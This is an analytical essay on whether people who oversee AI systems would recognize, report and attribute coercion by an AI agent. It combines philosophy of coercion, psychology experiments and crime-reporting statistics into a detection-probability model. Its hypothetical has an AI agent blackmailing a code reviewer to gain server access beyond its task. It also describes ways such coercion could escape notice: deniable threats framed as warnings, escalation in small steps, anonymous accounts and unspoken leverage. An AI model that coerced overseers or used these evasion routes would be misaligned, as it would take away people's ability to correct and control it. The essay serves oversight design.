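# Can overseers recognize and report being coerced by an AI system?

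## Why would coercion reveal itself?

Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening them with bad consequences if they refuse. Philosophers and lawyers have mostly studied how people coerce each other and how states coerce citizens. Coercion also matters for the oversight of AI systems, which often depends on one person being able to say no. That person is an overseer, with authority to approve, reject, correct or stop what an AI system does. A second AI system can hold the same role as an automatic reviewer. If an AI system could threaten its overseers into saying yes, their authority would do little to control it.

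A common reassurance is that nobody could miss a threat from an AI system, because a threat works only once its target understands it. Coercion should therefore be easier to detect than deception, which can succeed without the victim ever finding out.

Suppose a software engineer reviews code written by an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with little step-by-step direction. The agent's changes go into the product only if she approves them. She is about to reject one because it would give the agent more access to the company's servers than its task needs. The agent then posts a message in the review, threatening to have a genuine log sent to her manager if she rejects the change, and telling her that the log shows she skipped two security checks last month.

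### What a threat needs in order to work

Most current discussion of coercion goes back to a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who tried to state exactly when one party coerces another. The simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* has six conditions. Applied to the engineer, they come out like this:

1. The agent aims to keep her from rejecting the change.
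2. It communicates a claim to her.
3. According to the claim, rejecting the change will lead the agent to do something that makes rejection the worse option for her.
4. She finds the claim credible.
5. She does not reject the change.
6. Part of her reason is to make the threatened consequence less likely.

It is debatable whether a program has aims in Nozick's sense, but the overseer faces the same choice either way. Condition 2 requires communication, and condition 4 requires belief. Condition 6 requires that she decide because of the threat, which excludes the case where she approves the change because she has come to like it.

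The simplified list leaves implicit a further condition on understanding. A university handout on Nozick's article, *Coercion* (2026), gives the fuller version, in which the target must also know that the other party has threatened her. In the example behind it, a man shouts "One more step, and you are dead!", meaning that he will shoot. His listener sees a loose rock hanging overhead, takes the shout for a friendly warning and stands still. On Nozick's account, the shouter has not coerced anyone. The handout adds that the extra condition may be superfluous, because on J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts, a threat that nobody takes as a threat has not succeeded as one.

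But the listener did stand still, as the shouter wanted, without knowing that he was threatening her. So the claim that coercion requires recognition is partly a matter of definition. Nozick doesn't call it "coercion" when the target fails to recognize the threat, but the target can still end up doing what the other party wanted.

The same trouble arises wherever a threat resembles a warning. *Coercion* explains Nozick's test for telling them apart, which depends on the speaker's motive. Suppose an employer announces that the factory will close if the workers vote for a union. If the employer would prefer to stay in business and has committed to closing only to deter the vote, the announcement is a threat. If the employer would close anyway and only wants the workers to know, it is a warning. If the employer would close anyway but makes the announcement to deter them, the classification is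 disputed. Now suppose that every rejected change at the engineer's company sets off an audit, which would bring the log to her manager without any action by the agent. The agent's message, lightly reworded, could then be a warning, and she couldn't tell which it was from the words alone. A deniable threat exploits this ambiguity, because its wording lets its maker claim afterwards that it was a warning, a joke or a passing remark. How often people misread such messages is an empirical question.

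Nozick's list also requires that the coercion succeed. If the engineer rejects the change anyway, he would say that the agent tried to coerce her and failed. Kiener reports in *Coercion*, his entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that most theorists agree with Nozick here, though many writers interested in the coercer's technique do not. For oversight, it is more useful to count failed attempts as coercion, as these writers do, because a company wants to know that its agent threatens reviewers whether or not a given reviewer gave in.

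### The argument, step by step

With these conditions in hand, the case for thinking that coercion reveals itself runs as follows.

1. A threat changes a decision only through the target's belief that refusing will cost her more than giving in.
2. Nobody forms that belief without receiving the threat, grasping which decision it concerns and finding it credible.
3. So everyone who gives in to a threat knows about it, and every successful threat leaves a witness.
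4. Trickery depends on a mistake, and people tend to correct the mistakes they notice, so trickery works best on someone who never notices.
5. An institution is therefore more likely to find out that someone has coerced its overseers than that someone has tricked them.

Steps 1 and 2 restate Nozick's conditions. Step 3 needs amending because, as in the example of the man and the rock, a person who gives in knows the consequence and what would trigger it, but may not know that anyone is making a threat. She may also not know who is making it. An anonymous email about the skipped checks could sway the engineer as much as a signed one if she believed it. Recognizing a threat is therefore separate from attribution, which is knowing who or what made it. A company needs both to shut down the right AI agent.

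### Is manipulation hidden?

Step 4 depends on the assumption that the alternative to coercion is hidden from the target. This alternative is usually called manipulation, which means influencing someone by trickery or by playing on their weaknesses, without giving reasons they could openly weigh. Philosophers disagree about what these cases have in common, which matters here because only some of their accounts imply that manipulation is hidden.

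Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, write that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning that the target is not aware of it and could not easily become so. If they are right, step 4 is close to true by definition. Nozick, by contrast, makes recognition part of the definition of coercion.

Robert Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as trickery in a broad sense. The manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short by being false, an emotion by not fitting the situation, and attention by dwelling on what matters less. An agent that manipulated the engineer this way would send no threat. It might describe the wider server access as routine and put it at the end of a long list of harmless edits, so that she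 stopped paying attention before she reached it. Concealment helps a good deal in producing the faulty belief, but it is not part of Noggle's definition.

Other philosophers count some forms of pressure short of coercion as manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) describe a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient remains unconvinced but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Nothing in this exchange is hidden. Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are also open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats them as a serious problem for the hidden-influence account, since it is difficult not to notice that someone is nagging you. The engineer would likewise notice the pressure if the agent told her that her rejection would waste a week of the team's work and that everyone would know she was responsible.

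A teenager who nags for a new phone manipulates without hiding the intention, so the hidden-influence account can't be saved by saying that manipulators hide their intentions. In Gregory Whitfield's weaker version (2020), manipulators use methods that obscure their intentions and make them deniable. It is doubtful whether this covers nagging either, but it describes a threat disguised as a warning rather well. Coercion and manipulation therefore overlap in how open they are, because manipulation can be as open as a threat and threats can be deniable too. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) distinguish coercion from manipulative pressure by strength alone, with coercion involving incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. A difference in strength gives no reason to expect a difference in what the target notices.

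The self-revealing argument therefore supports a narrower claim than people usually make with it. Because it compares open threats only with successful trickery, it gives no reason to think that a threat is easier to detect than a guilt trip.

### Coercion without a message

A rival view of coercion gives less weight to the threat itself. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, calls Nozick's line of thought the "pressure" approach, because it identifies coercion with pressure on the target's will, and contrasts it with an older "enforcement" approach. On the enforcement approach, a powerful agent coerces someone by creating or using a large difference in power to limit what that person can do. A threat is one way of using that power. Handcuffs and prison cells are others, and this approach treats them as central examples, whereas Nozick excludes them. Anderson's earlier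 paper, *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, describes the underlying choice as one between accounts focused on the target, which explain coercion by how the target's situation changes, and accounts focused on the coercer.

The self-revealing argument belongs wholly to the first group, because it starts from what must go on in the target's head. On the enforcement approach, coercion can occur even when the target feels no pressure. Anderson, for example, counts the law against murder as coercive even if everyone who obeys it would have refrained from murder anyway. The powerful party also doesn't always have to state a demand. A large man and a small, unarmed woman can deal with each other as equals as long as he gives her real assurance that he will not use his strength. Once he indicates that he might, the difference in strength can affect all their later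 dealings.

An AI agent could occupy a similar position. Suppose it runs the company's payment system and once let payments stall for a day after a rejection. Reviewers might then approve its changes for months without receiving a threatening message. Step 1 of the argument would not apply, and a reviewer who wanted to complain would have no particular event to complain about. Direct force is easier to detect, because an engineer whom the agent has locked out of the review system will certainly notice. Coercion is harder to detect when everybody quietly adjusts their decisions to what the agent could do.

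Anderson's account of credibility raises a further problem for the argument, even where the threat is explicit. He imagines Smith demanding $50 from Jones and threatening to smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer. For Nozick, it is enough that Jones believes paying will make the smashing less likely. Anderson asks why Jones believes this, since Jones might be able to lock the car in a garage, disarm Smith, retaliate, or turn to the police and the courts, and Smith might gain nothing by carrying out the threat once Jones has refused. Such a threat has force only when Jones lacks these defences and Smith has a reason to follow through.

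The question about the police is about reporting. If the engineer trusted the security team to stop the agent and to treat her skipped checks leniently, the agent's message would put little pressure on her. If she gives in, it is partly because she expects no such help. It follows, though Anderson does not draw the conclusion, that the witnesses left by successful threats (step 3) will tend to be the targets who see least point in telling anyone.

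Unfamiliar threateners raise the opposite problem. In Anderson's account, bluffs work because others like the bluffer have carried out their threats. If the threatener's power is new to the target, she may not believe the threat even when she should be frightened. An engineer who has never heard of an agent emailing anyone's manager may dismiss the message, reject the change and never mention it.

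### From the target to the institution

Steps 1 to 3, suitably repaired, show that the engineer knows something. Step 5 is about what her company knows, and nothing earlier in the argument connects the two. The connection runs through her: she has to tell someone, and that person has to believe her. Detection probability, written D, is the chance that the responsible institution learns of an attempt at coercion through its target:

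$$D = r \times s \times b$$

Here r is the chance that the target recognizes the attempt, meaning she understands that someone or something is threatening her in order to change her decision. s is the chance that, having recognized it, she reports it to a person or body able to act on the threat. Telling a friend does not count. b is the chance that whoever receives the report believes it. Each factor is conditional on the one before, so the product follows from the chain rule of probability and does not assume that the three are independent. They probably are not, since a blunt written threat is easy to recognize and prove, which raises r and b, but may also frighten the target into silence, which lowers s.

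The self-revealing argument concerns only r. At most, it shows that r is close to 1 for threats that work. D can still be tiny, because a product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor. For example, with the invented values r = 0.95, s = 0.3 and b = 0.7, D is about 0.20. Perfect recognition would raise it only to 0.21, while doubling the reporting rate would raise it to about 0.40. Similarly, even if people recognize threats more often than trickery, that advantage can disappear if they report threats less readily than they report having been fooled.

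D doesn't include every way the institution could find out. An automatic monitor might flag the agent's message in the review system without any help from the engineer. D also covers only a single attempt, whereas an agent that threatens many reviewers is exposed if even one of them speaks up and is believed. If D is 0.1 and the attempts are independent, the institution has about an 88 per cent chance of learning of at least one in twenty attempts. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because an agent that can choose its targets will presumably choose people with something to hide.

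Once the engineer has recognized the threat, she decides whether to give in and whether to report it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | She reports | She stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **She complies** | The change goes through, but the company can reverse it and stop the agent | Silent compliance: the change goes through and the company knows nothing |
| **She refuses** | The company keeps the change out and learns about the agent | Silent refusal: the change stays out and the company knows nothing |

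Silent compliance is plainly the worst of these. Complying and then reporting is better than it sounds, at least where the damage is reversible, and an institution that punishes people for giving in will receive fewer of these reports. Silent refusal is the easiest to overlook, because the engineer did her job by judging the change correctly and holding firm. The company's records show only an ordinary rejection, so the agent keeps its access and can submit the same change tomorrow to a colleague with a worse log.

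## Do threatened people recognize coercion as coercion?

If coercion is obvious to its targets, r, the chance that a target understands she is being threatened, should be close to 1. The evidence is mixed. People who read a description of a threat say that threats are among the most obvious forms of influence. But in surveys about their own jobs, many more people report specific acts of harassment than say they were harassed.

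### How obvious people think threats are

Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, compiled a list of 42 techniques that people use to influence each other in conversation, from flattery and logical argument to intimidation. Pilot participants found two of them unclear, so the 164 people in the main study, all recruited in the UK, rated the other 40. Each participant imagined someone trying to talk them into something they were reluctant to do, such as handing over money or stealing from their employer. They then rated every technique from 1 to 7 on several scales. One scale measured how hidden the speaker's intentions would be, and another ran from persuasion (1) through manipulation (4) to coercion (7). These are some of the average ratings:

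| Technique | How hidden (7 = most hidden) | Persuasion (1) to coercion (7) |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 1.71 | 6.60 |
| Forcefulness | 1.84 | 6.44 |
| Intimidation | 2.06 | 6.35 |
| Peer pressure | 2.66 | 4.87 |
| Stating contractual terms | 2.98 | 5.04 |
| Referring to a superior | 3.01 | 4.76 |
| Eliciting guilt | 3.13 | 4.49 |
| Presenting logical reasons | 3.54 | 1.92 |
| Using humour | 4.75 | 2.81 |
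| Being friendly and helpful | 5.06 | 2.96 |

Participants rated threats as the most obvious and most coercive of the 40 techniques. They thought friendliness and humour hid the speaker's intentions best, but considered both fairly harmless. Muir and colleagues had predicted nearly the reverse, that the most hidden techniques would be the manipulative and coercive ones. The ratings also give a reason, missing from the self-revealing argument, to think that threats are easier to notice than guilt trips.

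The boundary between coercion and manipulation was much less clear. When the researchers grouped the ratings statistically, two groups fitted best, one for persuasion and one for both manipulation and coercion. Ten of the 40 techniques fitted either group about equally well, including promising rewards, making an emotional plea and playing down the seriousness of a request. But 155 of the 157 sets of ratings for threats fell into the manipulative-coercive group.

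This is weaker evidence about r than it looks because the researchers described each technique to the participants. Anyone rating "threats" already knew they were dealing with a threat. The scenario also left out any relationship or workplace, whereas the engineer has to interpret a message from a tool she uses every day.

People may also misjudge how they would react to a threat. Participants rated how well threats would work on themselves at only 2.70 out of 7, and Muir and colleagues worry that people underestimate their own vulnerability. If so, people could also be overconfident about noticing threats. The ratings make it plausible that r is high for a blunt, explicit threat, but they don't measure how often people notice a threat that nobody has pointed out to them.

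### Reporting the act without the label

Harassment surveys come closer to this, because they cover respondents' real experiences. Researchers commonly use one of two methods. They ask directly whether the respondent has experienced sexual harassment, or they list specific behaviours, ask which of them she has experienced, and decide for themselves which count as harassment.

*Reported Incidence Rates of Work-Related Sexual Harassment in the United States* (Ilies, Hauserman and colleagues, 2003) is a meta-analysis of such surveys, covering 55 probability samples (drawn at random from a known population) and more than 86,000 respondents. On average, 58 per cent of women reported potentially harassing behaviour at work, while 24 per cent reported sexual harassment.

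The two averages may come from different women, so dividing 24 by 58 doesn't show that women recognize about two fifths of the harassment they experience. The behaviours were also only *potentially* harassing, and a woman who ticks "crude jokes" and then says that nobody harassed her may be right. Much of what these surveys count also isn't coercion, since a crude joke, for example, makes no demand.

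Cortina and Areguin (2021) describe harassment as both a behavioural experience and a legal concept. A woman who doesn't use the word may therefore know exactly what her manager did and why, but doubt that it was illegal. People also differ in how readily they apply the label. *An Updated Examination of Gender Differences in Sexual Harassment Perception* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2001 meta-analysis in which women were more likely than men to call the same behaviours harassment, by about 0.3 standard deviations.

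The gap is still relevant to r, but r doesn't depend on the label "coercion". If the engineer says that the agent offered to keep her log away from her manager in return for an approval, she has recognized the threat, whether or not she would call it coercion. The surveys do show that the wording of the question matters a great deal. A company that asks its reviewers whether an AI agent has ever coerced them will probably hear of fewer cases than one that asks whether an agent has ever mentioned something bad that could happen to them if they rejected its work.

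### When a threat could be a warning

Some targets fail to recognize a threat in the stricter sense, because they don't realize that anyone is trying to change their decision. Deniable threats are designed to have this effect. When the agent gives the engineer a friendly "heads-up" about the audit that follows every rejection, she understands the consequence but can't be sure that the agent is trying to influence her.

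This uncertainty does surprisingly little to protect her. Let q be the probability, in her estimate, that rejecting the change will bring the log to her manager, and let L be what that would cost her. Let V be the value she places on making the right decision. Then she gives in when

$$qL > V$$

This condition doesn't include her belief about the agent's purpose. If the audit is coming either way, its effect on her job is the same whether the agent mentioned it as a threat or as a warning. So the agent can disguise its purpose, which lowers r, without weakening the pressure on her.

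The disguise may even add to the pressure. If she sees the message as a threat, she may think of asking the security team to block the agent, which lowers her estimate of q. If she sees it as a warning about company procedure, she sees nobody to block, so her estimate doesn't fall in this way. But if the hint is so faint that she misses the consequence, it won't influence her.

The ratings by Muir and colleagues offer some indirect support. Stating contractual terms and referring to a superior are roughly how someone would make a deniable threat in an office. Participants rated both on the coercive half of the scale, but found the speaker's intentions less obvious than with open threats. Estimating r would require knowing how often a reviewer would miss such a threat altogether, which these averages can't show.

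With a human colleague, the engineer could draw on what she knew of his motives. Muir and colleagues argue that a large language model's output can't be classified by intention, because such models don't have human-like intentions and most users have little insight into how the models produce text. Even if they are wrong about intentions, the lack of insight is a practical problem. Nozick's test depends on what the speaker would have done anyway, and the engineer has few ways of finding that out about an AI agent. Her doubt can also become a reason to say nothing, but the earlier problem is that she may not think there was a threat to report.

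### When the decision feels like her own

A mild threat can cause a different failure, in which the target notices the pressure and gives in, but later comes to believe that she would have made the same decision anyway. This idea comes from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which says that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict, and reduce it by changing one or the other. A severe threat is reason enough to give up something one wants, but a mild threat is a weaker reason, so someone who gives in to it may make up the difference by deciding that she didn't want the thing much.

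Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, tested this on 22 children at the Harvard Preschool, all about four years old. Each child ranked five toys by choosing between them in pairs. The experimenter put the child's second-favourite toy on a table, said he had to run an errand, and told the child not to play with that toy. In the mild version, he said he would be annoyed if the child played with it. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was "just a baby". He watched through a one-way mirror for ten minutes, then returned and had the child rank the toys again. Every child went through both versions, about 45 days apart on average.

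None of the children played with the forbidden toy under either threat, so the mild threat secured obedience just as well as the severe one. The difference lay in how they ranked the toy afterwards:

| | Ranked it lower | No change | Ranked it higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Severe threat | 0 | 8 | 14 |

Aronson and Carlsmith suspected that the toy rose in the rankings after the severe threat merely because it had been singled out. To check, they gave half of the children a third session, in which the experimenter took the toy away with him and made no threat. Seven of these 11 children ranked it higher, four didn't change their ranking and none ranked it lower. The result was close to that for the severe threat, which suggests that the mild threat, not the severe one, changed the children's opinion of the toy.

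If overseers behave like this, they could easily fail to recognize mild threats as coercion. Suppose the agent tells the engineer that the team lead would be a little disappointed if she rejected the change. She approves it, and by the next day she has decided that the extra server access was reasonable after all. If someone asked her a month later whether the agent had ever pressured her, she might honestly say no.

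The experiment supports only part of this story. It measured how much the children liked a toy, not whether they thought leaving it alone had been their own idea, and presumably they still remembered that the experimenter had forbidden it. Even after the mild threat, fewer than half of them ranked the toy lower. There was some sign that the effect lasted. After 45 days, 5 of the 11 children who received the mild threat first still ranked the toy lower, compared with 2 of the 11 who received the severe threat first, but Aronson and Carlsmith acknowledged that this difference was not statistically significant. *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965) describes a similar experiment in which children who had left a desirable toy alone under a high or a low threat got a second chance to play with it several weeks later, without the threat. According to OpenTextBC's textbook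 chapter *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, the effect did last for weeks.

It is also uncertain whether dissonance findings hold up. There doesn't seem to be a large modern replication of the toy experiment, but there is one of induced compliance, a related method in which participants argue for a position they reject. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 participants through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Some wrote arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition fees, after a reminder that they were free to refuse. Others were simply told to write the same kind of essay. A third group wrote about something neutral.

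Dissonance theorists had long expected that people who felt free would change their minds most, because they couldn't blame the essay on the experimenter. They used the same reasoning to explain why a mild threat is more persuasive than a severe one. The reminder did make participants feel freer, but it had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The difference between the two groups was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. The 1983 experiment behind the replication, with ten people in each group, had found a difference of 2.40.

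Critics objected that participants in the instructed group still felt moderately free, so they too may have experienced dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), members of the replication team, replied in *When Replication Fails* that nine earlier studies had reported even higher feelings of freedom in the equivalent group, and that the researchers who ran them had still interpreted the results as support for the theory. Sleegers and colleagues agreed that one failed replication doesn't refute the theory as a whole. They also found that the earlier induced-compliance experiments had mostly used small samples, often 10 to 20 people per group.

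The replication did find that people who argued for the unpopular policy ended up 0.26 standard deviations less opposed to it than people who wrote the neutral essay, whether or not they had felt free to refuse. They may have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. If so, a company that makes its reviewers write a justification for every approval could be helping a coerced reviewer believe in the decision she was pushed into.

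The claim that mild threats are harder to recognize as coercion than severe ones rests mainly on forbidden-toy experiments with children and on a theory whose best-known method failed its largest test. The claim could still be true, but putting a number on it would be unwise.

### When the pressure grows in small steps

Pressure can also build so slowly that no single message stands out. Muir and colleagues asked about each technique separately, but they note that people usually combine techniques or use them in sequence. Their example is a romance scam, in which friendliness, humour and personal disclosure build a relationship that the scammer later uses to extort money. Participants considered these early steps harmless and found their purpose hardest to see.

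In the engineer's case, the agent might begin by thanking her for her quick approvals. A few weeks later it mentions that rejections are holding up the release, and then it starts listing reviewers by how often they reject changes. Eventually it asks whether she would like last month's log included in the weekly summary. If she compares each message only with the previous one and notices only increases in pressure larger than t, then n increases just below t can raise the pressure by almost nt without her noticing any of them.

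This model is deliberately simple, and real people don't compare a message only with the previous one. Many reviewers who saw only the question about the log would find it suspicious. Small steps therefore work best when combined with deniability, so that even the last message has an innocent reading. Small steps also leave the engineer without an obvious moment to report. After the second message she has little to complain about, and by the last she has been going along with the agent for weeks.

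### Knowing about the threat but not its source

Even a target who recognizes a threat may not be able to tell who made it. If an anonymous email openly threatens the engineer over her skipped checks, r is probably close to 1, but the sender could be the agent, a colleague who wants the release to go out on time, or an outsider who has broken into the company's systems. An agent that can open its own accounts can also pose as a person, and real incidents have already involved false identities.

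The detection probability D doesn't include attribution. To stop the agent, the company also has to trace the threat to it. If a is the chance of doing so once it has received and believed a report, then the chance that the engineer's report exposes the agent is

$$D \times a = r \times s \times b \times a$$

If the company traces half of the reported threats to their source, the earlier invented figure of 0.20 drops to about 0.10.

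The engineer's report can be enough to expose an AI system even if it says only "somebody is threatening me," because her company may be able to compare the email with the agent's activity logs. A confident wrong guess is more dangerous than a report that names no one. If she blames the colleague who has been pressing her about the release date, the company may investigate him while the agent keeps its access. The opposite mistake is also possible. If a person sends a threat through the agent's account, the company may shut down the agent but leave the person in place.

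## How often do people who know they were threatened report it?

The second factor in the detection probability is s, the chance that the engineer reports a threat she has recognized. Estimates of s for other people who have received threats range from about 3 to about 60 per cent.

To calculate s, divide the number of people who reported a threat by the number who recognized one. Institutions usually know only the first number, because they don't hear from people who recognized a threat but didn't report it.

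### Counting victims without asking them

In one case, investigators could also count the victims who did not report. Hive was a criminal group that used ransomware, software that locks an organization's files until it pays. In July 2022 the FBI secretly gained access to the group's control panel. For seven months, while Hive continued its attacks, the FBI could see who the victims were, and it gave many of them the keys to unlock their files. When the US authorities and their European partners shut Hive down in January 2023, FBI director Christopher Wray said that only about 20 per cent of the victims had reported to law enforcement, according to Rev's *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript* (2023).

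Hive demanded $3 million from a hospital in Louisiana and $5 million from a school district in Texas. Its victims couldn't open their own files, so they could easily see what would happen if they refused to pay. Nearly all of them must have recognized the threat, so the 20 per cent is nearly a direct measurement of s.

The usual alternative is a survey, which has a built-in bias. Someone who hides a threat from the police may also hide it from an interviewer. Suppose everyone who reported a threat mentions it in the survey, while a share u of those who stayed silent conceal it a second time. The survey then finds a reporting rate of

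$$s' = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)(1-u)}$$

If the true reporting rate is 20 per cent and half of the victims who did not report the threat also do not mention it in the interview, the survey rate will be 33 per cent. Forgetting also raises the survey rate if people mostly forget the threats they did nothing about. The Hive figure avoids both problems because the list of victims came from the attackers' systems.

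A company could copy this method by keeping every message its AI agents send to reviewers, searching the log for threats, and checking how many of them the reviewers reported. The search would miss anything an agent sent by another route, such as an anonymous email account, and deniable threats would be hard to identify. For blunt threats, it would give the company an estimate of s for its own reviewers, which a survey of other people's experiences can't provide.

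Wray's figure is still rough. He didn't say exactly which victims he was counting. The FBI had offered keys to more than 1,300, while the U.S. Department of Justice put the total at more than 1,500 in over 80 countries. Some victims abroad may have reported to their own police without the FBI hearing of it. The FBI also reached some victims very early, giving one foreign hospital a key before negotiations with Hive had begun, and victims it had already contacted had little reason to report. For both reasons, the share that would have reported if the FBI hadn't contacted them first could be higher than 20 per cent.

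But former agents and officials had expected a much lower number, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks*. One of them, Austin Berglas, said that operators of critical infrastructure had become much better at calling the FBI after years of government outreach. Many of Hive's victims were schools, hospitals and similar organizations, so victims of other ransomware groups may report less often.

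Axios also reports that organizations fear that if they call the FBI, agents will demand too much access to their networks, their names will come up in later lawsuits, or the attackers will leak their data. In a 2021 survey by the security firm Talion, about 45 per cent of cyber professionals thought that involving law enforcement would slow down data recovery and distract their IT teams. The engineer has less reason to worry about access, because her company's security team already has access to the systems. But the AI agent has threatened to release a damaging log, and she may well fear that reporting the threat will lead to its release.

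The larger difference is that Hive's victims were organizations. When a hospital loses access to its files, dozens of employees know within the hour, and managers and lawyers decide together whether to call the police. The engineer may be the only person who has read and understood the agent's full message, and she decides alone whether to report it.

### Extortion in Mexico

The largest body of data on individuals comes from Mexico, where the national statistics institute, INEGI, surveys households about crime every year. Its *Encuesta Nacional de Victimización y Percepción sobre Seguridad Pública (ENVIPE)* (2025) covered 102,076 dwellings and asked about crimes committed in 2024. Extortion made up 17.1 per cent of an estimated 33.5 million crimes, or about 5.7 million cases.

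INEGI's questionnaire describes extortion to respondents as threats, pressure or deception used to demand money or goods, or to make someone do something or stop doing it. The part about making someone do something would cover an AI agent that demands an approval. Because the description includes deception, it also covers some cases that are closer to manipulation than to coercion.

INEGI places 97.0 per cent of these extortions in what it calls the hidden figure, which includes both extortions that victims did not report and those they reported but prosecutors never investigated. The reporting rate must therefore be somewhat higher than the remaining 3.0 per cent. Across all crimes, prosecutors opened an investigation for 70.5 per cent of reports. If they did the same for extortion, victims reported about 4.3 per cent of cases (3.0 ÷ 0.705). If prosecutors investigated only one report in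 three, the reporting rate would still be only 9 per cent.

The next year's results were no better. INEGI visited 102,032 dwellings for the 2026 edition between February and April, according to ABC Color's *Solo uno de cada 100 delitos en México tuvo una resolución positiva* (2026). La Razón's *Cifra de víctimas de ilícitos baja, pero sigue impunidad* (2026) puts the hidden figure for extortion at almost 98 per cent. Prosecutors opened investigations into roughly three quarters of all reported crimes, so the same calculation gives a reporting rate for extortion of just under 3 per cent.

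The Mexican authorities are part of the reason for this, but they may not be the only one, so the finding could still be relevant to a software company. When the 2026 survey asked why people hadn't reported a crime, 35.8 per cent called it a waste of time and 13 per cent said they distrusted the authorities, as Crónica's *El 74% de los mexicanos se sienten inseguros* (2026) reports. Others mentioned long procedures, hostile officials or a fear of extortion. The first answer is well founded, since only 1.1 per cent of all crimes in 2025 ended in a result that favoured the victim, according to ABC Color. However, these reasons cover every kind of crime, and people who have received a threat may have others.

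But the same population reports most car thefts to the same authorities. In INEGI's 2025 results, the hidden figure for the theft of a whole vehicle was only 35.7 per cent, so owners reported at least 64 per cent of these thefts. Insurance probably explains part of the difference, because an owner who wants a payout usually needs a police report. People will deal with an institution they distrust if they get something out of it, and extortion victims apparently expect to get very little.

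Comparing extortion with fraud is a more direct test of the claim that coercion reveals itself. La Razón notes that the hidden figure for fraud in the 2026 survey was close to that for extortion. Respondents can only mention frauds they have discovered, so the survey compares recognized trickery with recognized coercion, and people seem to report the two about equally rarely. On this evidence, if coercion is easier to detect overall, it must be because victims are more likely to recognize it or because others believe their reports more readily.

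INEGI runs a separate survey of businesses every two years. The 2026 edition sampled 36,442 businesses between March and May, and extortion was the most common crime against them, at 26.2 per cent of the total, according to Crónica's *INEGI* (2026). La Razón's *Sin denuncia o una indagatoria, 92% de delitos contra la IP* (2026) puts the share of all crimes that businesses reported at 9.9 per cent, barely more than the 9 per cent for households. These figures don't include a separate reporting rate for extortion.

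The hidden figure was 93 per cent for the smallest businesses and about 70 per cent for large companies, so large companies must have reported at least three crimes in ten. The difference may be because large companies have staff whose job includes dealing with the authorities, or because they suffer different crimes. An overseer at a large company would at least have somebody to pass the matter to. La Razón attributes almost six in ten unreported crimes to the conduct of the authorities, including distrust, slow procedures and bad past experiences. Wasted time accounted for 35.3 per cent, and in 16.2 per cent of cases the business thought the crime too minor to report.

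### Threats against election officials

The highest reporting rates come from people who were threatened because of their jobs. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, regularly surveys the local officials who run elections in the United States. In its *Local Election Officials Survey* (2024), 14 per cent of 735 officials said someone had threatened them because of their work. Of these 105 people, 54 per cent had reported the threat to law enforcement and 45 per cent had not. Most of those who reported it went to their local police.

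A year later the reporting rate was slightly higher. The Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2025* (2025), which had 858 respondents, found that nearly two in five threats went unreported, so about 60 per cent were reported. The increase may well be due to chance, because only 105 people answered the question in 2024. That year's figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points, before allowing for weighting.

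The Brennan Center weights its results to represent all regions and sizes of jurisdiction. Its sample sizes show that 68 of the 105 officials (65 per cent) had reported a threat, eleven points above the weighted figure, so officials in the kinds of places given more weight must have reported less often. The weighting can't correct for who chose to answer. Only about one in ten of the officials invited in 2025 responded, and those who had told the police about a threat may have been more willing to answer the survey.

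The rate also reflects how many officials reported a threat more than how many threats were reported. An official who received ten threats and reported only one could answer yes. D is the chance of learning about a single attempt, so the rate that belongs in the formula could be lower than 54 or 60 per cent.

Not all of these threats were coercive, either. The survey defined a threat as an explicit or implicit expression of an intention to harm the official or someone close to them, so it didn't have to include a demand. A voter who promises revenge for the last election is trying to frighten the official, but there may be no decision left to change. In 2024, however, 12 per cent of officials were concerned about pressure to certify results in favour of a particular candidate or party. That is close to the engineer's position, because it also involves an approval that someone else wants.

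The Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026) reports that 14 per cent of election officials had been threatened, 65 per cent of them in person, usually at the office.

### Which of these people resemble overseers?

The table gives the share of cases that victims reported, except in the rows for election officials, which give the share of officials who reported a threat.

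| Who received the threat | Source of the count | Reported to | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations attacked by Hive, 2022–23 | The attackers' own systems | Law enforcement | About 20% |
| Mexican adults, extortion in 2024 | Survey of 102,076 dwellings | Prosecutors | About 4% (estimate) |
| Mexican adults, extortion in 2025 | Survey of 102,032 dwellings | Prosecutors | Just under 3% (estimate) |
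| Mexican businesses, all crimes in 2025 | Survey of 36,442 businesses | Prosecutors | 9.9% |
| US election officials, 2024 survey | 105 officials who had received threats | Law enforcement | 54% |
| US election officials, 2025 survey | Survey of 858 officials | Law enforcement | About 60% |

All of these rates count only reports to the police or prosecutors. An election official who told only the county administrator about a threat counts as not having reported it, as does a shopkeeper who told only his brother. For the engineer, the internal report is the one that matters, because the security team can stop the agent that afternoon whether or not she also calls the police.

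Overseers might report threats more often than the table suggests, because writing to an internal security team is a smaller step than going to the police. They might also report less often, because a colleague on the security team may know an engineer's manager, and what the engineer reports could affect her next promotion, whereas a police officer has no say in her career.

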